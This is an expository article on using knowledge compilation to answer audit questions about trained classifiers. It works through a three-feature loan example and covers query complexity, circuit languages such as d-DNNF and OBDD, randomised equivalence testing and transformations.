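# Knowledge compilation and AI auditing: which questions about a trained model can be answered efficiently

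## Audit questions as questions about a Boolean function

Knowledge compilation is a technique from logic-based artificial intelligence. A program rewrites a logical function once into an equivalent form with a special structure, then uses that form to answer many later questions quickly. The rewriting can take a long time and the result can be very large, so the choice of form matters. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by which questions each answers quickly and how large each gets. An engineer can use the map to pick the most compact form that quickly answers the questions an application needs. *Knowledge compilation* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2024) names explainable AI among the areas that have benefited from the method. The method is relevant there because a trained classifier also computes a function, from inputs to decisions.

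Many of the questions people have about classifiers come up in audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Much of this work has nothing to do with functions. For example, auditors use records and interviews to check whether a developer documented its training data, kept logs or let the right people sign off a release.

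*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2024) separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a well-known audit based on a system's outputs, in which ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. The journalists had no access to its formula, but by comparing scores with outcomes they found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk at about twice the rate of white defendants.

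Knowledge compilation can only answer questions about input-output behaviour. It goes further than ProPublica could, because its answers cover every possible input, not just the people in a set of records. It also needs more access, because it requires a full description of how the classifier computes its decision. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous work on a model in isolation cannot establish that a company's practices are safe, because risk also arises from computing hardware and from how the company governs itself.

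### A loan classifier with three features

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features of each applicant: A, a stable income; B, savings; and C, a previous default. These features have eight possible combinations. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the classifier approves the loan when A + B − C is at least 1. The lender later retrains it, and the second version approves when the applicant has savings and either a stable income or no previous default, that is, B and (A or not C).

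| A (income) | B (savings) | C (default) | A + B − C | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

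If we write each applicant as three digits in the order A, B, C, version 1 accepts four inputs: 010, 100, 110 and 111. (Logicians call an accepted input a "model" of the function, whereas in machine learning a model is the trained system.) Version 2 accepts 010, 110 and 111. The two versions disagree only about applicant 100, who has a stable income, no savings and no default.

A Boolean function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every combination of 0s and 1s, and it is the same function no matter how a machine computes it. Version 1 adds and subtracts, but A + B − C ≥ 1 holds exactly when at least two of three favourable facts hold: income, savings, no default. The logical formula "(A and B) or (A and not C) or (B and not C)" therefore expresses the same function without arithmetic. Researchers have translated real classifiers in this way. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020), in *On Tractable XAI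 Queries based on Compiled Representations*, point to a line of work that pairs various types of classifiers with Boolean circuits that behave identically, and Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, did this for a kind of neural network.

### The eight queries

In the map's vocabulary, a query is an operation that returns information about a function without changing it. Darwiche and Marquis study eight of them. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as "savings" or "no default". A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of them holds. A term joins literals with "and", so it describes a partial profile of an applicant, with some features fixed and the rest left open.

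| Query | What it establishes | An audit question of this kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The function accepts at least one input | Can version 1 ever approve anyone? | Yes, for example 010 |
| Validity | The function accepts every input | Does version 1 approve everyone? | No, it rejects 000 |
| Clausal entailment | Every accepted input satisfies a given clause | Does everyone whom version 1 approves have a stable income or savings? | Yes |
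| Implicant | The function accepts every input that fits a given term | Do a stable income and savings together guarantee approval by version 1? | Yes |
| Equivalence | Two functions accept exactly the same inputs | Are versions 1 and 2 identical? | No, they differ on 100 |
| Sentential entailment | One function accepts every input that another accepts | Does version 2 approve everyone whom version 1 approved? | No, it rejects 100 |
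| Counting | The number of accepted inputs | How many of the eight profiles does version 1 approve? | 4 |
| Enumeration | A list of all accepted inputs | Which profiles does version 1 approve? | 010, 100, 110, 111 |

Clausal entailment naturally expresses lending policies such as "nobody gets a loan without at least one of these". We can check "income or savings" by hand by confirming that each of the four accepted inputs has a 1 under A or B. A clause may also be a single literal. Entailing "no default" would mean that version 1 never lends to anyone who has defaulted, which is false because it approves 111.

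The implicant query runs in the other direction, from a partial profile to the decision. If A = 1 and B = 1, only C remains open. Version 1 approves both 110 and 111, so income and savings guarantee approval whatever the credit history. Income alone does not, because version 1 rejects 101. An auditor needs this check when a lender tells a customer "we approved you because of your income and savings", because the explanation holds only if those two facts guarantee approval. With three features there are 27 partial profiles, since each feature can be 1, 0 or open, and 7 of them guarantee approval by version 1. Four of those are the complete profiles that it accepts. The other three are "A and B", "A and not C" and "B and not C".

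Equivalence shows only whether two versions differ, so sentential entailment, which has a direction, is often more useful for comparing them. Version 1 approves everyone whom version 2 approves, but version 2 rejects applicant 100, whom version 1 approves. Version 2 is therefore strictly harsher. If entailment held in both directions, the two functions would be equivalent. The single changed row also changes the answers to other queries. Under version 2, every approved applicant has savings, which was not true under version 1, and "stable income and no default" no longer guarantees a loan.

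Counting gives 4 of 8 for version 1 and 3 of 8 for version 2. These are shares of possible profiles, whereas a lender's actual approval rate depends on how common each profile is among applicants. Approval rates for groups also build on counting. All eight queries cover every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has. An auditor who finds a troubling accepted input should check that such an applicant could exist before drawing conclusions from it.

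### Reading a complexity table

With three features, anyone can use the table above to answer all eight queries. Real classifiers can have many more features, so it matters how fast the work grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The input here is the description of the function, plus the clause, term or second function if the query needs one. Darwiche and Marquis measure a circuit's size by its number of connections. This can be much smaller than the number of possible applicants, which doubles with every added feature.

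Computer scientists sort problems into classes, and four of them are enough to follow the map:

- **P** contains the yes/no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the yes/no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Consistency is the standard case. The proof is one approved applicant, and checking it means running the classifier once.
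- **coNP** contains the questions where every "no" has such a proof. Validity, clausal entailment, implicant, equivalence and sentential entailment all belong here, because a single counterexample refutes each of them. Applicant 100 did that twice above.
- **#P** (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many such proofs exist. Counting accepted inputs is one. It is at least as hard as consistency, since anyone who has the count can see whether it is zero.

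Enumeration fits none of these classes because any algorithm must output the whole list of accepted inputs, which may be enormous. The map therefore allows enumeration's running time to grow with the length of that list as well as with the size of the function.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Consistency, also known as Boolean satisfiability, is central to this question. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, places satisfiability among tens of thousands of problems, called NP-complete, for which a fast algorithm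 for one would give a fast algorithm for all. Satisfiability is NP-complete even for circuits with just two layers of gates, as an earlier post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), notes. No one knows a polynomial-time method for satisfiability or for the counting problems in #P.

This is why a typical entry on the map reads "no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP". Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96% in November 2026. Such an entry does not imply that a question needs exponential time. Aaronson had earlier cut his estimate from 97% to 95% because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The entries also describe the worst case over all functions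 of a given form, so questions about a particular classifier may be much easier to answer than its class suggests.

### Offline and online cost

Writing down the decision for each possible input, as in the loan table, is the most obvious way to make every query easy. A list of the accepted inputs is one of the forms on the map, and all eight queries run in time polynomial in the length of the list. But making the list this way means testing every possible input. A computer that tests a billion applicants a second gets through all combinations of 30 features in about a second, while 60 features take about 37 years.

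Shi and colleagues used handwritten digits as a case study, with images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. A classifier of these images has 256 binary features and therefore 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, or about 10⁷⁷. The same computer would need more than 10⁶⁰ years to go through them all.

Testing a sample cannot prove that a property holds for all inputs. If an auditor can only submit applicants and observe the decisions, the classifier may still reject an untested profile after approving a million others. To establish validity this way, the auditor would have to try every profile. A faster method has to use the function's internal structure, as compilation does.

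Compilation splits the work into two phases. In the offline phase, a program called a compiler rewrites the function into the chosen form. In the online phase, the auditor queries that form. Darwiche and Marquis describe the aim as moving as much of the work as possible into the offline phase, where the time it takes is spread over all the online queries. If compiling takes time K, and a question takes time r on the original classifier and q on the compiled form, then compilation saves time overall once the number of questions exceeds K / (r − q). With invented figures, a ten-hour compilation that cuts each answer from a minute to a hundredth of a second saves time overall after about 600 questions.

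The method therefore suits people who have many questions to ask. For this reason, Darwiche and Marquis accept a form as a target for compilation only if it supports clausal entailment in polynomial time. They consider a fast consistency test insufficient, because a given function needs that test only once, whereas an auditor can ask about many different clauses. Each feature can appear in a clause as it is, appear negated or be left out, so the digit images allow 3²⁵⁶ possible clauses, far more than any auditor could check.

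Retraining and size can each cancel the benefit of compiling a classifier. A compiled form describes only the version that was compiled, so when the lender moved from version 1 to version 2, any compiled form of version 1 stopped describing the classifier in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so a classifier that changes often has to be recompiled often. Size matters because "fast" on the map means polynomial time in the size of the compiled form. If that form is exponentially larger than the original classifier, a polynomial-time query on it may be no faster than going through the applicants one at a time.

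## Which circuit properties make which questions fast

Darwiche and Marquis start from a very general form, negation normal form (NNF), and obtain all the others by restricting it. An NNF is a circuit of and-gates and or-gates in which negation applies only to input variables. The formula for version 1 of the loan classifier, "(A and B) or (A and not C) or (B and not C)", is an NNF with nine connections: two into each and-gate and three into the or-gate. In this field, a language is a set of circuits that obey the same restrictions.

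Every Boolean function has an NNF, but the unrestricted language supports none of the eight queries in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even for NNFs with only two layers of gates, consistency is NP-complete and validity is coNP-complete. A fast method for any of the other six queries would also give a fast method for one of these two. The queries are hard because parts of a circuit can interfere with one another, and each property below rules out one kind of interference.

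### Decomposability

An and-gate is decomposable if its branches share no variables. A circuit whose and-gates are all decomposable is a DNNF (decomposable negation normal form). The formula for version 1 is a DNNF because each of its and-gates joins literals of two different features.

To test consistency, a program makes one pass from the inputs to the output and marks every gate that some applicant could make true. It marks every literal, every or-gate with at least one marked branch, and every and-gate whose branches are all marked. In version 1 every gate gets a mark, so the classifier would approve at least one possible applicant. Darwiche (2000) notes in *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* that the pass takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

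Without decomposability, the rule for and-gates can give the wrong answer. For example, an and-gate might have the branches "income or savings" and "neither income nor savings". Some applicants satisfy the first branch and others satisfy the second, so the rule marks the gate, even though no applicant satisfies both. Decomposability prevents this error by requiring the branches to concern different features, so any partial profile that satisfies one branch can be combined with any that satisfies the other.

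Conditioning, which means fixing some features to given values and simplifying the circuit, reduces clausal entailment to a consistency check. To check that everyone whom version 1 approves has income or savings, the auditor assumes the opposite, A = 0 and B = 0, and tests whether the circuit still accepts anyone. Every and-gate now has a false branch, so the whole circuit simplifies to false and the clause holds. For the clause "no default", the auditor sets C = 1, which leaves "A and B". This is consistent, so the clause fails, and setting A and B to 1 gives the counterexample 111. Conditioning only removes variables, so the simplified circuit is still a DNNF and the same pass works on it.

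Enumeration also uses these two operations. The program builds a tree of partial profiles one feature at a time and keeps a branch only if the circuit conditioned on it is consistent. On version 1 it keeps both A = 0 and A = 1. It then drops the branch with neither income nor savings and keeps the other three combinations of A and B. Adding C turns these into 010, 100, 110 and 111. Every branch it keeps leads to at least one accepted input, so with n features and m accepted inputs it needs at most about 2nm consistency tests. For a classifier of 256-pixel images that accepted only a thousand images, that would be about half a million tests, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for trying every image.

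### Determinism

Adding up the counts for each branch of the same circuit gives the wrong answer. Each and-gate in version 1's formula fixes two features and leaves one open, so it accepts two profiles, and the three gates' counts add up to six. The true count is four, because all three gates accept applicant 110, which the sum counts three times. Checking validity one branch at a time fails for a related reason. Neither branch of "savings or no savings" holds for everyone, but together they cover every applicant. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides validity or counts accepted inputs on DNNFs. *An FPRAS for Model Counting for Non-Deterministic Read-Once Branching Programs* (2024) does give a fast randomised approximation of the count for one class of non-deterministic diagrams.

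An or-gate is deterministic if no input makes two of its branches true. A DNNF with only deterministic or-gates is a d-DNNF. We can write version 1 as a d-DNNF by splitting on income first and then, for applicants with an income, on savings:

(A and (B or (not B and not C))) or (not A and B and not C)

The counting algorithm gives each literal the value 1, multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates. Multiplying works because the branches of a decomposable and-gate share no features, so every combination accepted by one branch can be paired with every combination accepted by the other. Adding counts no input twice because the branches of a deterministic or-gate never accept the same input.

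The program must also adjust for variables that a branch leaves out. The inner or-gate has the branches "B" and "not B and not C". The first doesn't mention C, so it covers two profiles of savings and credit history. The program doubles a branch's count for each variable that is missing from that branch but appears in another branch of the same gate. The inner gate's count is then 2 + 1 = 3. The and-gate with A leaves this count unchanged, and the branch for applicants without an income adds 1, for a total of 4. Without the doubling, the program would return 3. Darwiche and Marquis call a circuit smooth if all branches of each or-gate mention the same variables. A program can smooth any d-DNNF by joining "C or not C" to a branch that lacks C. Darwiche shows that this enlarges the circuit by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables.

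If a circuit supports efficient counting, validity and implicant checks are efficient too. A function of n features is valid exactly when its count is 2ⁿ. Version 1 has a count of 4 rather than 8, so it is not valid. To check whether income and savings guarantee approval, the auditor sets A = 1 and B = 1 and counts over the remaining feature. Both of its values lead to approval, so income and savings together guarantee it. With income alone, only 3 of the 4 remaining combinations lead to approval, so income does not guarantee it.

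Darwiche treats the count as a polynomial with one variable for each literal and computes all its partial derivatives in a second pass, from the output back down to the inputs. These derivatives give the new count after adding, dropping or flipping any single literal. Suppose the auditor has fixed A = 1, where version 1 approves three profiles. The two passes show that two of these have savings, one has a previous default, and version 1 would approve one profile if A were 0 instead. Recounting for each change would give the same numbers, but with 256 features it would take hundreds of passes.

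Of decomposability, determinism and smoothness, only decomposability makes queries easier by itself. Darwiche and Marquis find that determinism without decomposability leaves all eight queries as hard as on NNF, as does smoothness alone.

The queries also extend beyond yes/no features. In a classifier, one variable may stand for "income above 30,000" and another for "income above 50,000", in which case the second cannot be true when the first is false. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) treats formulas over such conditions. It proves that for suitably constructed d-DNNFs, the validity and implicant queries reduce to the ordinary Boolean ones, so they can still be answered in polynomial time.

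### Decision and ordering

The d-DNNF for version 1 is visibly deterministic because its branches start with A and "not A", or with B and "not B". Darwiche and Marquis call this the decision property, which means that every or-gate has the form "(X and something) or (not X and something else)". We can draw such a circuit as a decision diagram, in which each node tests a feature and the applicant follows one of two branches until a leaf gives the decision. An FBDD (free binary decision diagram) tests each feature at most once on any path, which amounts to decomposability. If a path could test income twice, it might require a stable income at one node and no stable income at another, and no applicant could follow it.

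FBDDs support exactly the same queries on the map as d-DNNFs. The decision property matters mostly for building circuits, because a program can easily check that X and "not X" exclude each other. But deciding whether an arbitrary or-gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, as *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists four state-of-the-art d-DNNF compilers, C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD, and notes that they typically produce "decision-DNNFs", which combine decision nodes with decomposable and-gates.

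Comparing two classifiers calls for something more. An FBDD may test savings before credit history on one path and after it on another, so one function can have many different-looking diagrams. An OBDD (ordered binary decision diagram) tests the features in the same order on every path. Here are both versions of the loan classifier in the order A, B, C:

| Node | Feature tested | Version 1, if yes | Version 1, if no | Version 2, if yes | Version 2, if no |
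|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (income) | node 2 | node 3 | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | B (savings) | approve | node 4 | approve | reject |
| 3 | B (savings) | node 4 | reject | node 4 | reject |
| 4 | C (default) | reject | approve | reject | approve |

These diagrams are as small as they can be for this order. A program minimizes a diagram by working up from the leaves, merging any two nodes that test the same feature and lead to the same places, and deleting any node whose two exits lead to the same place. Once the order is fixed, each function has exactly one minimal OBDD, so a program can check whether two functions are equivalent by comparing their minimal diagrams. The loan diagrams differ only in the "no" exit of node 2, and following that exit with C = 0 leads to applicant 100.

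A program can test in polynomial time whether two OBDDs are equivalent, even if they use different orders. It walks through one diagram and conditions the other on each answer. Suppose version 2 tests savings first and rejects if there are none. Conditioning version 1 on B = 0 leaves "A and not C", which doesn't always reject, so the two functions differ. If several paths lead to the same node, the conditioned diagrams from those paths must all be equivalent for the two functions to match. The program can check this because those diagrams share one order, and it needs to keep only one of them for each node.

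A fast check of sentential entailment does depend on a shared variable order. To test whether version 2 approves everyone whom version 1 approves, a program follows both diagrams together, looking for an applicant whom version 1 approves and version 2 rejects. Because both diagrams test A, then B, then C, the program only has to remember its current pair of nodes, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Here it finds such an applicant, with A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, so entailment fails. The reverse check finds no applicant whom version 1 rejects and version 2 approves, so version 1 approves everyone whom version 2 approves.

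If the second diagram tested C first, the program would have to store earlier answers until the other diagram tested the same variables, and the number of combinations to store can grow exponentially. Darwiche and Marquis cite a proof that deciding whether two OBDDs with different variable orders accept a common input is NP-complete. An auditor who wants to compare successive versions of a classifier should therefore compile all of them with the same order.

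A shared tree can replace a shared order. Structured circuits use a binary tree whose leaves are the features, and every and-gate splits the features along that tree. One such language, the SDD (sentential decision diagram), branches on formulas over groups of features instead of single features. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) notes that entailment between two SDDs on the same tree takes polynomial time. It also gives a method for joining two structured d-DNNFs with "and" when they share a tree, in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

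This conjunction method also tests entailment between structured d-DNNFs, because f entails g exactly when "f and g" accepts as many inputs as f. Version 1 accepts four inputs, version 2 accepts three, and both accept the same three. Version 2 therefore entails version 1, but not the reverse. Capelli and colleagues recently added another tree-based language, tree decision diagrams, which have a unique minimal form, as OBDDs do.

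### The query table

Darwiche and Marquis collect these results, and those for several older forms, in one table. Two of the older forms are flat formulas called CNF (conjunctive normal form), which joins clauses with "and", and DNF (disjunctive normal form), which joins terms with "or". The prime implicates form is a CNF that lists every minimal clause the function entails, and the prime implicants form is a DNF that lists every minimal term that guarantees acceptance. In the table, "yes" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "no" means none exists unless P = NP.

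| Language | Consistency | Validity | Clausal entailment | Implicant | Equivalence | Sentential entailment | Counting | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DNNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | open | no | yes | yes |
| FBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | open | no | yes | yes |
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
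| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CNF | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Prime implicates | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prime implicants | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| List of accepted inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

From NNF down to the fixed-order OBDD, each row supports at least as many queries as the one above it. The remaining rows don't follow this pattern. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) sorts twelve circuit classes along three independent axes: how a class uses conjunction, whether it follows a fixed order or tree, and how far it restricts its or-gates. A language can be strong on one axis and weak on another, and the flat forms vary in further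 ways.

CNF and DNF are duals. As a CNF, version 1 is "(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C)". A term guarantees approval if it shares a literal with every clause. "A and B" does, since A satisfies the first two clauses and B satisfies the third. "A" alone shares no literal with "B or not C", and applicant 101, who makes that clause false, is rejected. An auditor who only wants to check the reasons a lender gives for approvals can therefore work directly on a CNF, without compiling it. But deciding whether a CNF accepts any applicant is the satisfiability problem.

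A DNF makes it trivial to check whether any input is accepted, because any term without a contradiction describes an accepted input, but checking validity and implicants is hard. Every DNF is a DNNF, and the extra restriction of flatness makes no additional queries efficient.

The prime forms support every query except counting. Version 1's prime implicates are the three clauses of its CNF, and version 2's are "B" and "A or not C". To test whether version 2 entails version 1, an auditor only has to compare the two lists and check that each of version 1's clauses contains one of version 2's. Each does, so version 2 entails version 1. The reverse test fails because none of version 1's clauses is contained in "B", so version 1 does not entail version 2.

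The same lists do not make it easy to count the inputs that satisfy all the clauses, because the clauses overlap in complicated ways. Counting is #P-complete even when every clause joins two positive literals, and Darwiche and Marquis use this result to rule out fast counting for prime implicates. Version 1 has this simple form if we rename "no default" as a positive feature. The prime forms therefore allow fast validity checks without fast counting, although any form that allows fast counting also allows fast validity checks.

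### Testing equivalence with random numbers

Darwiche and Marquis left the equivalence entries for d-DNNFs and FBDDs "open" in 2002 because nobody had found a polynomial-time test or shown that one would imply P = NP. No later result appears to have settled either case. In practice, a randomised test can check equivalence. Darwiche and Marquis credit Blum, Chandra and Wegman with the 1980 version for FBDDs, and Darwiche and Huang with its extension to d-DNNFs.

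The test turns each circuit into a polynomial. It replaces each feature X with a number z and "not X" with 1 − z, then multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates, as in the counting pass. It needs no adjustment for missing variables, because z + (1 − z) = 1. If the features are independent and each z is the probability of its feature, the result is the probability of approval. Amarilli and colleagues note that this computation takes linear time on d-DNNFs.

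For the loan classifier, write a, b and c for the three numbers.

- Version 1 becomes a(b + (1 − b)(1 − c)) + (1 − a)b(1 − c).
- Version 2, written as "B and (A or (not A and not C))", becomes b(a + (1 − a)(1 − c)).

Determinism ensures that a d-DNNF's polynomial has the value 1 at every accepted input and 0 at every rejected one. The original three-term formula for version 1 is not deterministic, and its polynomial has the value 3 for applicant 110. Decomposability ensures that no variable is multiplied by itself, so the polynomial has no squares or higher powers. The values of such a polynomial at the 0/1 points determine it completely, because we can write it as z times its value at z = 1 plus (1 − z) times its value at z = 0, and repeat this for each variable in turn. Two d-DNNFs are therefore equivalent exactly when their polynomials are identical.

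Expanding the polynomials symbolically could take exponential time, so the program evaluates both at one random point instead. It calculates in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, to keep the numbers short. In the field of 101 elements, with random values a = 2, b = 3 and c = 5, version 1 gives 34 and version 2 gives 18, so they are different functions. Another d-DNNF for version 1, which splits on savings first, also gives 34.

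Different results prove that the functions differ. Two different functions can also give equal results by chance, but this is unlikely. The difference between the two polynomials is linear in each variable. If it is not zero everywhere, at most one value of the first variable makes it zero for all values of the rest. A random choice from a field of q elements hits that value with probability at most 1/q. The same holds for each further variable, so the error probability for n features is at most n/q.

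In the loan example the difference is a(1 − b)(1 − c), the polynomial of applicant 100. This is zero only if a = 0, b = 1 or c = 1, which happens with probability just under 3% in the field of 101 elements. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests language models on a textbook about randomised algorithms. It includes a proof for free diagrams, written by Google's Gemini, that uses a field of at least 2n elements. The bound on the chance of missing a difference is then one half, and each repetition of the test halves it.

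Using a larger field is simpler. For 256 features, an auditor can calculate modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. After a single evaluation of each circuit, the error bound is about 2⁸/2⁶¹ = 2⁻⁵³, or one in nine quadrillion. A second run with fresh random numbers squares this bound. Because the probability depends only on the random choice, the bound holds for any pair of circuits, even one designed to fool the auditor, provided the designer cannot predict the random numbers.

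If the two functions differ, the auditor will usually want an applicant on whom they disagree, and can find one by conditioning. For the two loan versions, the auditor fixes A = 0 and repeats the test. It shows no difference, so A must be 1. The difference remains after fixing B = 0 and then C = 0, so the two versions disagree on applicant 100 (A = 1, B = 0, C = 0). The search takes one or two tests per feature, and running both classifiers on the applicant confirms the result.

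Pote and Meel (2021), in *Testing Probabilistic Circuits*, extend the idea from whether two circuits are equal to how close they are. They treat each circuit as a probability distribution over its accepted inputs and measure the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. With equal weights, applicant 100 has probability 1/4 under version 1 and 0 under version 2, and the distance between the versions is 1/4.

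Pote and Meel's algorithm draws inputs at random from one circuit and compares the probabilities the two circuits give them. It needs about 1,200 samples to distinguish distances below 5% from distances of 25% or more with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. It correctly decided all 475 of their benchmarks within an hour. They also find that, under standard conjectures, DNNFs have no polynomial-time equivalence test, so determinism matters for the randomised method too.

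The open entries are unlikely to become a "no", because if equivalence of d-DNNFs were coNP-hard, the fast randomised test would give a fast randomised algorithm for satisfiability. A "yes" would require a fast deterministic test. Equivalence of d-DNNFs is a special case of polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, report that the best deterministic algorithms for this problem take exponential time on general circuits. They also recount a theorem of Kabanets and Impagliazzo, which shows that a fast deterministic algorithm for general circuits would prove lower bounds on circuit size that researchers have sought for decades.

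A method that works only for d-DNNFs would not necessarily have such consequences, because their polynomials are much more restricted. *An Algebraic Rigidity Framework for Order-Oblivious Deterministic Black-Box PIT of ROABPs* (2026) notes that deterministic polynomial-time tests already exist for arithmetic programs that read each variable once and in a fixed order. These programs are the arithmetic analogues of OBDDs, whose equivalence is also easy to test.

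### Transformations

A transformation returns a new circuit in the same language, which the auditor can then query. For instance, to study the applicants whom version 1 approves and version 2 rejects, the auditor has to negate version 2 and join the result to version 1 with "and". Darwiche and Marquis record which languages allow such steps in polynomial time. In their table below, "no" means no polynomial-time method exists, and "no*" means none exists unless P = NP.

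| Language | Condition | Forget one variable | Forget any number | And, two circuits | And, any number | Or, two circuits | Or, any number | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | yes | yes | no* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DNNF | yes | yes | yes | no* | no* | yes | yes | no* |
| d-DNNF | yes | no* | no* | no* | no* | no* | no* | open |
| FBDD | yes | no* | no | no* | no | no* | no | yes |
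| OBDD | yes | yes | no | no* | no | no* | no | yes |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| CNF | yes | yes | no* | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| DNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prime implicates | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Prime implicants | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| List of accepted inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

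Conditioning is fast on every class of circuit, and clausal entailment, implicant checks and enumeration all rely on it. Conjunction is much harder. Joining two DNNFs with an and-gate usually destroys decomposability, because the two circuits share variables. A program can restore it by making a separate copy for each combination of the shared variables' values. With 20 shared binary features, that means about a million copies, and two versions of the same classifier normally share all their features.

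Fixed-order OBDDs avoid the problem because an algorithm can conjoin two of them by working through pairs of nodes, as in the entailment test. But the result can be as large as the product of the two sizes, so a long series of conjunctions may still grow exponentially. For prime implicates, even a single conjunction can cause exponential growth. Darwiche and Marquis give a family of pairs in which one function has a single prime implicate and the other has mk, while their conjunction has (m + 1)ᵏ + mk. For m = 3 and k = 10, lists of 1 and 30 clauses combine into a list of 1,048,606.

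Negating a decision diagram only requires swapping "approve" and "reject" at the leaves. Negating a DNNF is harder. A program that could always do it quickly could also test validity quickly, by checking whether the negation is inconsistent, and validity on DNNFs has no fast algorithm unless P = NP. Nobody knows whether d-DNNFs have a polynomial-time negation, although *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) rules it out for structured d-DNNFs. Because f entails g exactly when "f and not g" is inconsistent, any language with fast negation, conjunction and consistency testing also supports fast sentential entailment. Fixed-order OBDDs have all three.

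Forgetting removes variables while keeping everything the function implies about the others. Forgetting C from version 1 gives "A or B", which accepts every combination of income and savings that leads to approval for at least one credit history. An auditor might use this to hide features that are irrelevant to a question. To forget a variable in a DNNF, the program replaces each of its literals with "true". For C in version 1's three-term formula, this gives "(A and B) or A or B", which simplifies to "A or B".

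The same replacement on a d-DNNF also gives a correct circuit, but it can destroy determinism. If we forget income in the d-DNNF for version 1, we get "(B or (not B and not C)) or (B and not C)". The true count for this circuit is 3, because version 1 never approves an applicant with a default and no savings, whatever the income. But both branches of the outer or-gate accept applicants with savings and no default, so the counting pass would count them twice and return 3 + 1 = 4 out of 4, which would mean that every combination of savings and credit history can lead to approval. The manual of Tractables, a software library for such circuits, also warns that its counting function no longer applies after forgetting.

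## How much size each property costs

Each restriction that helps a language in the query table also rules out some compact circuits. Darwiche and Marquis compare languages by succinctness. A language L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every circuit α in L₂ has an equivalent circuit β in L₁ with |β| ≤ p(|α|), where |α| is the size of α. If the reverse does not hold, L₁ is strictly more succinct. The definition ignores polynomial growth, so two languages can count as equally succinct even if one always requires the square of the other's size, such as 100 million connections instead of 10,000.

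Succinctness concerns whether a small equivalent circuit exists, regardless of how long it takes to find. For example, a CNF that accepts nobody is equivalent to the single leaf "reject", the smallest possible OBDD. But a compiler can output that leaf only after establishing that the CNF accepts nobody, which requires solving the satisfiability problem. A positive succinctness result therefore shows that a small circuit exists, but not that a compiler can find it quickly. A negative result is stronger, because it means no compiler can produce a small circuit, however long it runs.

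From most to least succinct, the order is: DNNF, d-DNNF, FBDD, OBDD, OBDD with a fixed order, list of accepted inputs.

Every OBDD is an FBDD, every FBDD is a d-DNNF and every d-DNNF is a DNNF, so moving to a more general language in this chain requires no conversion. A list of m accepted inputs over n features does need converting, but a program can turn it into a decision tree with m accepting leaves and at most nm rejecting ones, then minimize the tree into an OBDD with any variable order. To prove that each step is strict, researchers need a function that is small in the more general language but very large in the more restricted one.

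### Functions that separate the languages

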